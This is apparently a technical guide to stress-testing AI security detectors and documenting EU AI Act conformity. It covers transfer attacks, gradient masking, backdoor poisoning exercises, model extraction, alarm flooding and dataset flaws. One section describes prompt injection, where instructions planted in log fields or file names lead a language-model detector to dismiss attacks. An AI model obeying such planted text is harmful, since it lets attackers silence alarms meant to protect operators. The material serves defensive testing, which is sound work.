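In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue that fast, simple attacks are the best choice for large-scale stress-testing. They trained a small neural network to imitate a random forest malware detector, then used the network to attack the detector. They used 9,693 Windows files for training and 1,195 for testing, each described by 30 features.

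They compared two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every feature once, by the same amount, in the direction that most increases the neural network's error. PGD took ten smaller steps and recalculated the direction each time. PGD is normally the stronger attack on the model it was developed against, but FGSM worked better on the random forest at all eight sizes of change they tried. These are four of them, measured in standard deviations of each feature:

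| Largest change allowed | FGSM success | PGD success | FGSM transfer score | PGD transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The transfer score is the success rate on the random forest divided by the success rate on the neural network. The published scores do not support Alevcan and colleagues' plausible explanation that PGD's changes don't carry over because they fit the quirks of the neural network too closely. If PGD had overfitted, it should have had a higher success rate than FGSM on the neural network. Dividing each random forest success rate by its transfer score gives about 66% on the neural network for both attacks at every size of change. This constant figure also conflicts with Alevcan and colleagues' statement that success on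 the neural network rose with the size of the change.

The "success" rates are also hard to interpret because they count every error on the altered files, including errors the detector would have made anyway. The random forest got 11.8% of the unaltered files wrong. The rates also include harmless files that the attack turned into false alarms, which don't help an attacker hide malware. The miss rate, which is easier to interpret, rose from 11% to 53% under FGSM and 44% under PGD at a change of 0.15, so the detector was vulnerable to changes in its features. Nobody turned the altered rows back into working programs, so the miss rate for real malware remains unknown.

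The statistical comparison between the attacks (*p* < 0.002) also covers only eight sizes of change on one pair of models, so it is weak evidence about other pairs. PGD's changes were also about 21% smaller on average than FGSM's. Alevcan and colleagues trained the neural network on the random forest's outputs for thousands of files, although they describe the attack as needing no access to the target.

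A test report should give the underlying error rates, as the study's composite "resilience index" shows. The published index is 55 under FGSM and 50 under PGD, which implies that the detector was more resilient to FGSM, even though FGSM did more damage. Applying the study's formula to its own figures gives about 47 under FGSM and 55 under PGD, which reverses the order.

Quick attacks are still useful. The whole procedure takes less than 15 minutes, so a vendor could run it on every new version of a detector, and any success is worth investigating. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness. Running only PGD in this study would have underestimated the vulnerability, and running only FGSM may do the same for the next detector. Nasr and colleagues' results with additional substitutes show how effective a stronger transfer attack can be. The study supports including FGSM among several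 attacks, but not using it in place of the adaptive test.

### When a weak attack makes a detector look strong

Many attack programs calculate a gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would affect the detector's score. A defence can disrupt this calculation without removing the weakness, a problem known as gradient masking. For example, a vendor might add a step that rounds every feature to the nearest whole number. Tiny changes then have no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and the program can't use it to choose which changes to make. The program's success rate might drop from 60% to 2%, although an attacker who made slightly larger changes would succeed as often as before.

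Researchers make this mistake often. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, cite 13 defences whose inventors overestimated their robustness even after guidelines on testing had appeared. They propose six checks that software can run automatically:

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or unavailable | Part of the detector blocks the calculation | Approximate that part during the attack |
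| Tiny changes make the score jump about | The detector contains randomness | Average over many runs |
| The search found an evasive version but returned another | A software error | Keep the best version found |
| The attack was still improving when it stopped | Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size | Adjust them and run again |
| The attack beats a substitute but not the detector | The substitute lacks part of the defence | Adapt the attack to the whole detector |
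| The attack fails even with no limit on changes | The search is stuck | Give it a different objective |

The last check is particularly useful because the expected result is known in advance. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack could turn the input into a harmless one, so it should always succeed. A high failure rate points to a fault in the attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) similarly notes that when a test uses only one fixed size of change, a failed attack can be mistaken for a robust model. Testing several sizes, up to a very large one, avoids this.

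If none of the signs appears, a stronger attack may still succeed. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which finds known kinds of fault but can't show that a program has no faults.

The choice of software library can matter as much as the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested 102 attack implementations on image classifiers and scored each by how close it came to the smallest successful changes that any of them had found. One widely used attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. A vendor could get a much better robustness result by using the weaker version, perhaps without knowing it. Similarly, in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a robustness index for security classifiers was higher under one attack mainly because that attack had malfunctioned.

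Average results can also make a detector look more robust than it is. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a figure such as 90% accuracy under attack does not show which samples are easiest to attack. A criminal with ten malware families can use whichever one evades detection with the least effort, so the report should list the smallest change that lets each family evade detection.

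Vendors often respond to a failed test by adding the successful attacks to the training data. In *REPLICANT* (2026), training on a more varied set of attacks gave better protection against an attack not used in training. The retest should therefore use a different attack from the one used in training and exceed the limits set for that attack. When Nasr and colleagues tried this kind of training on Magika, attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded almost every time. Training against 15-byte changes also cut accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%.

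### Automated testing tools

Auto-ART is a free tool that automates much of this work. According to Talluri (2026), it runs more than 50 attacks, checks for gradient masking, and produces reports that link the results to Article 15 and other rules. Its best feature is that it tests several kinds of change to the input. On ten image classifiers, robustness to the worst of these was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than robustness to the one kind researchers usually test.

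All ten models classify small pictures of things like cats and lorries. Talluri did not test a security detector, so there is no evidence yet of how well the tool finds weaknesses in one. The main masking check depends on gradients, and Talluri acknowledges that the check is less informative for components without them. Random forests and other decision-tree detectors, which are common in security, have no usable gradient.

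The tool's reported 92% detection rate for gradient masking is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Talluri chose the warning threshold to reach at least 92% on 12 configurations already known to have the problem. The rate therefore doesn't measure how many new cases the tool would catch.

Auto-ART also produces a security score that gives 40% weight to ordinary accuracy, 40% to the average failure rate of the attacks and 20% to mathematically guaranteed robustness. Suppose a detector has 99% accuracy and no guaranteed robustness, and is tested against ten attacks, of which nine always fail and one always succeeds. It scores 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0, or about 0.76 out of 1, even though anyone who knows the successful attack can evade it every time. A vendor should ignore the score and read the separate results.

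AI agents can now design attacks in addition to running them. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the 13% figure is no guide to what they can do today. The gap is still a reason to check that an automated attacker can break real detectors with known weaknesses before trusting it when it finds no weaknesses in others.

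An automated tool works well for running known attacks on every version of a product and catching obvious faults with little effort. It does not replace people who study the particular detector, and mapping the tool's output to Article 15 in a report does not strengthen the underlying tests.

### Poisoning and backdoors in retraining

Someone who can influence the training data can make a detector worse overall or give it a backdoor. A backdoored detector works normally except that it misses attacks that carry a particular marker. An ordinary test set contains no examples with the marker, so testing on it does not reveal the backdoor.

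The vendor can test its defences by poisoning an isolated copy of its own retraining system. Suppose the perimeter detector retrains each month on 10,000 clips. The tester adds a harmless, unusual symbol to 20 clips of intruders, labels them as foxes, and retrains the copy. A second copy trains on the same clips with correct labels. The tester compares the two copies on ordinary intrusions and on new intrusions with the symbol. If both miss 3% of ordinary intruders but the poisoned copy misses 70% of those with the symbol, the backdoor works and the usual tests would not have revealed it. Repeating this with 5, 50 and 200 clips shows how many clips an attacker would need to alter.

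Testing whether anyone notices the false labels is just as important. If a reviewer checks a random 5% of the labels, the chance of seeing at least one of the 20 false ones is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Raising that chance to 95% would mean checking about 14% of the labels. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every false label they check, and the test can also measure how often they do. At the end of the exercise, the team should restore the last clean version of the model while the tester times them.

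An attacker can also poison a detector without using false labels. Nassiri and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, studied models that learn from a set of labelled examples supplied with each new case. The poisoning attack changes only which examples the model receives, and all of them are genuine, unmodified network connections. A check for corrupted or altered records would miss this attack, so the vendor also needs to test whether it would notice a skewed selection.

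Attack samples in the training data are not harmful in themselves. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that adding altered malware with correct labels reduced evasion on both of its datasets. Testing the labelling process is therefore more useful than checking whether suspicious files are present.

The vendor should also try to install an altered version of a downloaded model component to check that the system rejects it. Such tests examine the controls around training, but they can't show that an existing model is free of backdoors, because nobody can try every possible marker.

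### Model extraction

In a model extraction attack, someone sends inputs to a detector, records the outputs and trains a copy on them. They can then develop attacks on the copy in private. The neural network in Alevcan and colleagues' study was such a copy. Attacks developed on it transferred to the original even though it classified 74% of files correctly, compared with 88% for the original.

A test should therefore measure how much a copy of the detector helps an attacker, as well as how closely the copy resembles the original. The tester can build copies from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of the detector's answers and record how often attacks developed on each copy evade the real detector. Like accuracy, overall agreement between the copy and the detector is a poor measure when attacks are rare, because a copy that never raises an alarm would still agree with the detector almost every time.

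The tester should repeat the exercise with the feedback the real product gives, which may be an exact score, a yes or no, or a visible reaction such as floodlights turning on. Hiding the score may raise the number of queries an attacker needs. If the vendor runs the product as a service, the test can also check whether unusual patterns of queries trigger a warning. Hiding the score and monitoring queries both do little against an attacker who owns a copy of the product and can query it offline as often as they like.

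### Alarm flooding

An attacker can overwhelm the people who check a detector's alarms with false ones, even while the detector works perfectly. Suppose a guard needs a minute to check each alarm, and the attacker triggers three a minute for 20 minutes. By then the guard has checked 20 alarms and 40 are waiting. If the real intrusion begins then and the guard checks alarms in the order they arrive, the guard will reach the intrusion's alarm 40 minutes later.

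The network team has a similar limit. Its four analysts can check 288 alarms a day, enough for the usual 200 or so false alarms and 17 real ones at the 0.7 threshold. If an attacker adds 2,000 false alarms, the analysts can check only 13% of the total. If they check alarms in random order, they would find about two of the 17 attacks the detector had caught.

A flooding test needs real staff, or at least a realistic model of how quickly they work, because the attack can delay their response even when the detector raises the alarm. The tester generates the alarms in a controlled way, stages an intrusion partway through, and measures the time until someone acts on it. The pass mark could be that the guard dispatches a patrol within two minutes in 95% of trials.

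Grouping similar alarms can reduce the guard's load, but it can also hide a real alarm. The test should include one intrusion on the same stretch of fence as the flood of alarms, where the software may add its alarm to an existing group or the guard may have muted the zone, and another elsewhere on the site. If only the second intrusion's alarm reaches the guard quickly, the grouping rule has created a blind spot.

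### Detectors built on language models

Some detectors use a language model to judge emails and log entries or to summarise alarms for an analyst. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in the text the model reads, such as a request to treat the event as routine. The model may follow an instruction placed in a file name, for example, which a conventional detector would process only as data.

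The basic test compares the model's verdict on a known attack record with its verdict on a copy that has an instruction added to a field an outsider controls. Because language models can give different outputs for the same input, the tester needs to run both versions several times. The test set should also include harmless text that resembles an injection, such as a security newsletter about injection attacks. Otherwise, the vendor's detector could pass by flagging every mention of instructions.

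If the model handles several records at once, an instruction in one may affect its verdict on another. The tester should therefore check the verdicts on all the records, including those the tester did not alter.

Testing against a fixed list of known injections is the weakest level of testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection and against attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. Talluri cites a benchmark of 629 injection tests in which GPT-4o's success rate at its ordinary tasks fell from 69% to 45%. GPT-4o is an old model and those tasks were not security monitoring, so the figures are a poor estimate for a current detector. The vendor has to test its own model, instructions and filters together, with testers who can revise their text after each failure.

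The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the model is allowed to do. If the model can close alarms or write rules that suppress them, one misleading log entry might suppress the alarms for a whole class of attacks. If it can only comment on an alarm that another program has raised, the worst outcome is a misleading comment, which may still persuade a tired analyst to dismiss the alarm. A vendor that limits the model to comments can test the limit by replacing the model with a program that always recommends closing the alarm and checking that the alarm stays open.

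## Checking that the suite itself is valid

A faulty stress-testing suite can pass a poor detector or fail a good one. Its attacks may be too weak, which makes a defence look stronger than it is, but many of the best-documented faults are in test data. The vendor should check the data first, because a wrong label or a hidden clue to the answer makes every result that depends on it unreliable.

### Wrong labels and broken records

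Much of the evidence concerns CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity with five days of simulated network traffic and attacks. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,264 citations for the paper behind both this dataset and its 2018 successor, so errors in the data could affect many studies.

In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) examined the original packets and the software that turned them into flow records. A connection over TCP, the internet's main protocol for reliable delivery, normally ends only after both sides have sent a closing packet. The software ended each record at the first closing packet and put the remaining packets in a new record with the same label. These extra records made up 25.9% of the dataset.

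The labels had a separate problem. The dataset's creators marked all traffic between an attacker and a victim during a set period as an attack, including connections that carried no data. For example, the server controlling the infected machines rejected about two in three of their connection attempts, but these were still labelled as attacks. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the records, counted failed attempts as harmless, and trained a random forest on both the original and corrected versions. With the corrected version, the F1 score rose from 0.60 to 0.99 for botnet traffic and from 0.77 to 0.95 for brute-force attacks on websites. Overall accuracy was 99% with both versions, so it did not reveal the problem.

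The higher scores on the corrected data do not prove that the new labels are right, because relabelling the hardest cases as harmless would also raise the scores. For example, the corrected data counts an alarm as false if an infected machine fails to reach its botnet server, but the power company would still want that alarm. The vendor should use the detector's intended purpose to decide what counts as an attack, and should keep failed attacks as a separate category.

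Other researchers have rebuilt the dataset. *Network Intrusion Detection* describes a version on which every tested algorithm performed better. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reported many more errors in the 2017 and 2018 datasets, including in how the creators carried out the attacks, and published their own corrected version.

Audits need checking too. Engelen and colleagues' table lists 447,362 relabelled attempts, exactly the number by which harmless records fell in an earlier step. The changes in the attack categories add up to only about 9,100, so the published figure looks like a mistake.

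Label errors limit how accurately a suite can measure a detector. If 5% of the perimeter suite's intrusion clips contain no intruder, a perfect detector will appear to miss 5% of intruders. Two people should independently label a random sample from the original video and compare their answers. If they find five wrong labels in 100, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%. Cases they can't settle should stay in the suite, because removing them would make the test easier than real use.

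### Duplicates and leakage

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) found that even in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, about 18% of the 2.1 million usable records were exact duplicates. If a tester randomly assigns 70% of the records to training and the rest to testing, a test record with one duplicate has a 70% chance of having that duplicate in the training data. The detector can then classify the test record correctly from memory.

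The vendor should remove duplicates before splitting the data. It should also group near-duplicates, so that each malware family, recording session or intruder's walk is entirely in either the training set or the test set.

Information can also leak through a detector's settings. A developer might choose the alarm threshold using the test set, or scale the training data using averages that include test data. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) call this data snooping in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least some data snooping in 73% and unrepresentative data in 90%. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls they looked for, and only 22% of the instances were discussed in the text.

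These percentages depend on judgement, although pairs of reviewers agreed closely. In a survey answered by 49 authors of the criticised papers, agreement with the findings averaged 63%. The sample contains only research papers, so vendors' private test suites may be better or worse.

Splitting the data by date can expose some leakage. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tested on the rest, one neural network's detection rate fell from 99.9% to 96.2%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%. The dataset covers only five days, so a longer period might have shown a larger drop.

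### Clues that give the answer away

Test data can contain clues that have nothing to do with the attack. Each type of attack in CIC-IDS2017 occurs on particular days and at particular times, and *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) suggests that this may help explain the near-perfect scores on this dataset.

Flood and colleagues used the 2018 dataset to test how timing affects CADE, a program that flags inputs unlike its training data. Removing the timestamps cut its F1 score from 0.87 to 0.12 for password guessing and from 1.00 to 0.05 for infiltration. But on a corrected version of the data, the infiltration score stayed above 0.99 without timestamps. Timing alone can't explain the drop on the original data, and the labelling errors probably contributed.

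Arp and colleagues found a similar clue in Android data. When the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malware from Chinese app stores, the Drebin detector caught 96.4% of the malware. When both came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%. In the first test, Google Play's web address was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

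In the perimeter suite, the clue might be the test team's van, parked in view during every staged intrusion. The vendor can check by digitally removing the intruder from a sample of clips, deleting the matching radar tracks, and running the detector again. If the detector still raises an alarm, it is reacting to something else in the scene.

### Comparing simulations with recordings

A simulated condition should affect the detector the same way as the real one. To check artificial fog, the vendor can film people walking the same routes in clear weather and in real fog, then add artificial fog to the clear recordings to match the real fog's visibility. If the daylight camera software misses 4 of 60 walks in artificial fog and 15 of 60 in real fog, the simulation is too easy. The vendor should also compare results by distance and posture, because the software can miss different people in the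 two tests even if the overall miss rates match.

Zaro cites Taori and colleagues, who compared hundreds of image models and found that robustness to synthetic changes transferred little to natural ones. None of those models used radar or monitored a fence, so the finding is a reason to run the comparison but does not predict its result.

For simulated traffic, the vendor can start by checking statistics that have a known normal range, such as the share of packets that are resent after getting lost, which is usually no more than 3%. Flood and colleagues found rates above 15% in CIC-IDS2017 and above 34% in Bot-IoT, another public dataset. Such high rates can make near-identical attacks look varied.

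Simulations can also have too little variety. Every denial-of-service attack (an attempt to overload a server) in CIC-IDS2017 targeted the same web page, so 97% of the responses were within 1% of 11,595 bytes. A detector could catch these attacks by recognising the size of one page. Flood and colleagues produced a more varied test by running the attack with 60 combinations of page size and attacker bandwidth.

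### Confirming that attacks still work

Altered attack records often break arithmetic rules that hold in real traffic, as in the botnet example earlier. Zaro checked eight such rules, all of which held for every unaltered test record. After alteration, between 74% and 93% of records broke a rule involving a changed feature, depending on the method. Zaro then repeated the main attacks with the rules enforced, and the results barely changed. This second run was needed to show that the invalid records had little effect on the original results.

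The vendor has to run the attack on an isolated network and measure its effect on the victim, because correct arithmetic does not show that the attack still does damage. DoS Hulk, a tool used for CIC-IDS2017, was supposed to keep a server's connections open but instructed the server to close them. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023) report in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* that denial-of-service attacks in several public datasets have little effect on well-configured servers. They want future datasets to include measurements of the victim's performance during each attack.

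Some attacks in public datasets never reached a working service. Flood and colleagues found attacks on closed ports, where no program was listening. They reviewed 38 papers and saw no sign in any of them that the writers knew about the failures.

The network vendor should run the original malware as well as the altered version. Some malware stays inactive on a test machine, so if both versions do nothing there, the vendor can't conclude that the alteration broke the malware.

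### Planted defects

The vendor also needs to know whether the suite can find a bad detector. An engineer from outside the test team can make 20 copies of the perimeter detector, each with one deliberate defect. One copy might have a raised threshold, another a camera clock that runs two seconds slow, and another a model trained without examples of people crawling. The engineer mixes these with unaltered copies and gives them to the testers without saying which is which.

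If the suite finds 17 of the 20 defects, its detection rate is 85%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 62% to 97%, so the suite could be missing more than a third of such defects. Finding 170 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 79% to 90%. With only 20 defects, the three missed defects are more informative than the percentage. If all three delay the alarm, the suite probably records whether an alarm occurred but not when.

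The unaltered copies matter because a suite that fails every detector would also catch every defect. In the test of 59 staged intrusions with no misses allowed, a detector with a defect that triples its miss rate from 1% to 3% fails about 83% of the time, but the unaltered detector also fails about 45% of the time. The vendor needs more trials to find small defects reliably.

Planted defects can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If the same suite finds nine real defects and catches 85% of all defects, the total is about 9 ÷ 0.85, or 10.6, which leaves one or two undiscovered. At the lower end of the interval for the catch rate, the total could be about 15. These estimates assume real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, but engineers can only plant defects they have thought of, so the true total is probably higher.

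Tools that produce mathematical proofs need similar checks. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Trivial baselines

A suite should also distinguish a good detector from a trivial one. The vendor can start by testing a program that always raises an alarm and one that never does, which quickly reveals scoring errors. A simple rule is a harder test for the suite. For the perimeter suite, the rule could be "raise an alarm if the radar detects anything within five metres of the fence".

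*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that some very simple methods nearly matched the more complex winning entries in a 1999 intrusion detection contest.

Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, a detector built from several neural networks, with a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows. The test data recorded Mirai, a type of malware, infecting a small network. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the attack traffic and Kitsune caught 88.2%. Harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began, which made the attack unusually easy to spot. The result is little evidence of how either method would perform on a busy network, but it shows that performance on this recording can't justify Kitsune's complexity.

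D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) tried the same idea on 17 security datasets in *Castles Built on Sand*. Their model makes one comparison for each feature, such as whether a connection sent more than a certain number of bytes, and averages the results. On a combination of the Canadian datasets, the area under its ROC curve was 0.97 for brute-force attacks and 0.98 for botnets, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

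On CTU-13, a botnet dataset, none of these one-comparison rules did better than guessing, but Flood and colleagues achieved perfect scores on several parts of the dataset with a random forest that used a single feature. They tested each part separately and allowed more than one cut-off, which may explain the difference. The vendor should therefore try several baselines before concluding that a test has no shortcuts. A baseline can also fail because the labels are wrong.

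A high baseline score does not always mean the data is faulty. Some events, such as a van driving through the fence, are easy to detect, and the suite should still include them. The report should give the baseline's error rates next to the detector's for each condition, so that a buyer can see where the detector improves on a simple rule.

### Repeating the test

A detector without random elements should raise the same alarms each time it runs on the same recorded data. If two runs differ, the vendor needs to find out why before trusting either result. Running the suite on different hardware may reveal a timing problem, such as a slower computer skipping video frames.

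Results from live trials will vary by chance even if nothing has changed. For recorded cases, the tester should compare the individual results as well as the totals. Two teams might each report ten misses in 200 cases but have only two misses in common, so they disagree on 16 cases.

A second team should be able to repeat the test from the written instructions alone. In network research, naming the dataset may not be enough. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that researchers using CIC-IDS2017 included different types of attack, which makes their results hard to compare. Catillo and colleagues report that several corrected versions of the dataset and its software now exist. The vendor should record a digital fingerprint of every data file, along with the software versions and random settings.

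Retraining causes more variation. Zaro trained each detector five times, changing only the random choices, including which records went into training. One neural network caught 88% of an unfamiliar type of botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four. A result for one trained copy is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the vendor uses the same method and pool of data.

### Independence from the developers

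Developers who see test results will use them, often without meaning to cheat. Suppose a vendor tries 20 versions of the perimeter detector, all with a true miss rate of 5%, on 60 intrusions each. If the results are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one version will miss none. The vendor would probably choose that version and report a perfect result, although it is no better than the others.

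To find out whether developers have tuned a detector to the test suite, the vendor can have a separate team build a second set of cases to the same specification and keep it from the developers. The team should first check that the two sets are equally difficult, for example by running an older detector on both. If the current detector then misses 4 of 200 intrusions in the original set and 18 of 200 in the hidden one, the developers have probably tuned it to the original cases. The hidden set becomes less useful each time the developers see results from it, so the vendor should limit and record how often they do.

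How much an outsider can check depends on their access. Owotogbe and colleagues describe auditors who can only query a system, those who can also inspect the model, and those who have the development records as well. An auditor who can only query the detector can run new tests on it, but needs the development records to find out how many versions the vendor tried and which results the developers saw.

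Independent anti-malware laboratories, such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives, choose their own samples and test products from many vendors, which makes it harder for a vendor to tune its product to the exact test cases. A buyer should still ask who paid for a test, whether the vendor could withdraw after seeing its results, and whether the laboratory used the product's normal settings.

### Predicting performance in the field

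Even a clean and repeatable suite may measure the wrong thing. Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, but the unfamiliar attack types it included as a check showed that this did not work. The first column of results shows each detector's worst score against attacks altered by up to a moderate amount. The second shows the average share it caught of attack types left out of its training. All the detectors had a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

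| Detector | Altered known attacks caught | Unfamiliar attack types caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 94.6% | 22.8% |
| 1D-CNN (neural network) | 90.9% | 25.8% |

A buyer who used the first column to predict the second would overestimate detection by 24 to 72 percentage points. The buyer would also see no reason in the first column to prefer the random forest to XGBoost, although the random forest caught almost twice as many unfamiliar attacks.

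The tree-based detectors do beat the neural networks in both columns. The columns' rank correlation is 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, but four detectors are too few to show much. A correlation at least that high would occur by chance 21% of the time, and even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. Zaro tested three of the detectors on the 2018 dataset, and both measures ranked them the same, which would happen by chance one time in six. The gaps there were still between 16 and 68 points.

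Catching unfamiliar attacks in a dataset is still only a laboratory measure. Comparing suite scores with results at real sites is more important, but public evidence on this is harder to find. Talluri found no field studies of attacks on AI systems in production among nine sources on robustness testing, though nine sources are too few to show that none exist.

Incident records are hard to check the suite against. A substation with four intrusions a year would take 15 years to record 60. Some missed intrusions also leave no trace, so a detector that misses most intrusions could have the fewest recorded incidents. Unannounced staged intrusions at customers' sites are a better standard because the vendor knows about every attempt. The vendor can run several versions of the perimeter detector side by side on the same intrusions, then check whether their ranking and miss rates match the suite's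 earlier results.

Anti-malware vendors can also compare their suite's scores for past releases with the results those releases later received from independent laboratories, which test many commercial products repeatedly. If the leading products differ by only a few missed samples, their order may be mostly due to chance, so the vendor should compare miss rates and their margins of error as well as rankings. A close match would show that the suite predicts results on an independent test with newer malware, but not that it predicts customers' losses.

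## Turning results into evidence of conformity

A good score, such as missing only one of 124 staged intruders in fog, does not by itself show that a perimeter detector meets Article 15. A reader also needs to know what the vendor claims, which equipment and conditions the test covered, and why the vendor chose its pass mark. The tested version must be the one on sale, because retraining can change the results.

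Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish testing from auditing in a similar way. Testing means recording how a system behaves under particular conditions, while auditing means judging whether the evidence is adequate for a defined claim and stating the limits of that judgement. The perimeter detector's vendor usually does both.

### One claim from hazard to instructions

The table follows a single claim through the vendor's paperwork, using hypothetical numbers.

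| Step | People walking through the fence line in fog | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Someone crosses unseen, then touches live equipment or damages a transformer | Risk management file (Article 9) |
| Requirement | At 50 metres' visibility, the complete system alerts the guard within ten seconds to at least 95% of walkers, with fewer than one false alarm a day | Test plan, dated before the first trial |
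| Test cases | 124 walks by 20 people over eight nights, with at most two misses, and 120 hours of fog without intruders, with at most one false alarm | Test plan |
| Result | One miss and one false alarm | Signed test report |
| Interval | With 95% confidence, a miss rate below 3.8% and fewer than 0.95 false alarms a day | Signed test report |
| Remaining risk | The misses that still occur, and fog denser than 50 metres | Risk management file |
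| Fallback | In denser fog, the screen warns the guard, who watches the live video and sends a patrol to wait at the site | Risk management file and instructions |
| Statement to the deployer | The tested visibility, both error rates and the need for a patrol in denser fog | Instructions for use (Article 13) |

The 5% limit on misses comes from the power company's decision to tolerate 0.2 undetected intrusions a year out of an expected four. Intruders can wait for fog, so the vendor assumes all four happen in fog. A miss rate of 3.8% would leave about 0.15 undetected intrusions a year, which is below the 0.2 the company tolerates. A customer that expects eight intrusions a year would have about 0.3 undetected intrusions. The instructions should therefore give the miss rate itself, so that each customer can do this calculation for its own site.

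Both confidence limits assume independent results. Listing the results night by night lets a reader check this assumption.

The fallback depends on the power company, which employs the guard. Article 14 lets a provider rely on oversight measures that the deployer carries out, as long as the provider identifies them before the sale. The provider still needs evidence that the measure works, such as a timed exercise on a foggy night.

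Each step should cite the previous one by document number, so that an inspector who doubts a sentence in the instructions can trace it back to the recordings of the 124 walks. The test report should also identify the software version and the alarm threshold, because the reported miss rate no longer applies at a site where an installer has raised the threshold.

### When the test fails

If the detector misses 11 of the 124 walkers, or about 9%, the vendor can fix it, narrow its intended purpose, add a safeguard or decide not to release it. Article 9(5) restricts this choice by requiring the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to use controls for risks that it cannot eliminate. The vendor therefore cannot substitute a warning in the manual for a feasible repair.

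The engineers might find that the software discards slow radar tracks in fog. They would then correct this in a new version and stage 124 new walks. They would also repeat the storm tests, because software that keeps slow tracks may raise more alarms about foxes and drifting plastic. The report on the failed test would stay in the file next to the new one.

If no repair works, the vendor could raise the minimum visibility from 50 to 100 metres, provided that new trials at 100 metres support the claim. Its brochure must give the same limit, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes uses specified in sales material. The vendor must still consider denser fog in its risk assessment, because Article 9(2) covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a guard leaving the detector on when the fog thickens.

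The vendor could also require a vibration sensor on the fence. The claim then covers a different system, so the vendor has to repeat the fog trials with the sensor installed. The instructions must make the sensor a condition of use in fog, or some customers will leave it out to save money.

The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. If it cannot, it should not release the detector. If a problem emerges after the sale, Article 20 requires the provider to act as soon as it has reason to think that the detector breaks the Act's rules. It must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the detector, and tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. A provider that discovers the 9% miss rate in a later retest may therefore have to act before its next planned update.

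### Where the documents belong

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the documentation duties changed mainly for smaller companies. Some of the relief that small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) already had now extends to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME category.

| Provision | What it requires for the test results | Main change in 2026 |
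|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | A technical file that demonstrates compliance, ready before the sale and kept up to date | Small mid-caps can also use a simplified form |
| Article 13 | Instructions that give the tested levels and the conditions that affect them | None |
| Article 17 | Written procedures for testing, data, changes and responsibilities | Requirements also take account of the size of small mid-caps |
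| Article 18 | Technical file and quality management documents available to authorities for ten years | None |
| Article 19 | Logs from the system in use, kept for at least six months | None |

Annex IV sets out the minimum contents of the file. Under its 2024 wording, the file must describe the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the metrics, and explain why the metrics suit the system. It must also contain test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. "All" would naturally include the report of the failed fog test. The Commission can amend Annex IV without new legislation, so the vendor should check the current text before settling on a template. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments were published on 24 July 2026, so templates from before that date may also miss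 the changes for smaller companies.

Under Article 13, providers must tell deployers what level of performance to expect. A provider that advertised the observed miss rate of 0.8% would be promising more than 124 trials can support. It would be more accurate to write "one miss in 124 walks, so the true rate is probably below 3.8%".

For now, Article 17(1)(e) may be the most important part of the article. Where harmonised standards do not cover a requirement, the provider must document how it will meet that requirement. No robustness standard is available, so an explanation of the stress-testing suite's design belongs in this documentation. Article 17 also requires the provider to specify which tests it runs before, during and after development, and how often. A small vendor can have simpler procedures, but Article 17(2) still requires the rigour needed for the system to comply.

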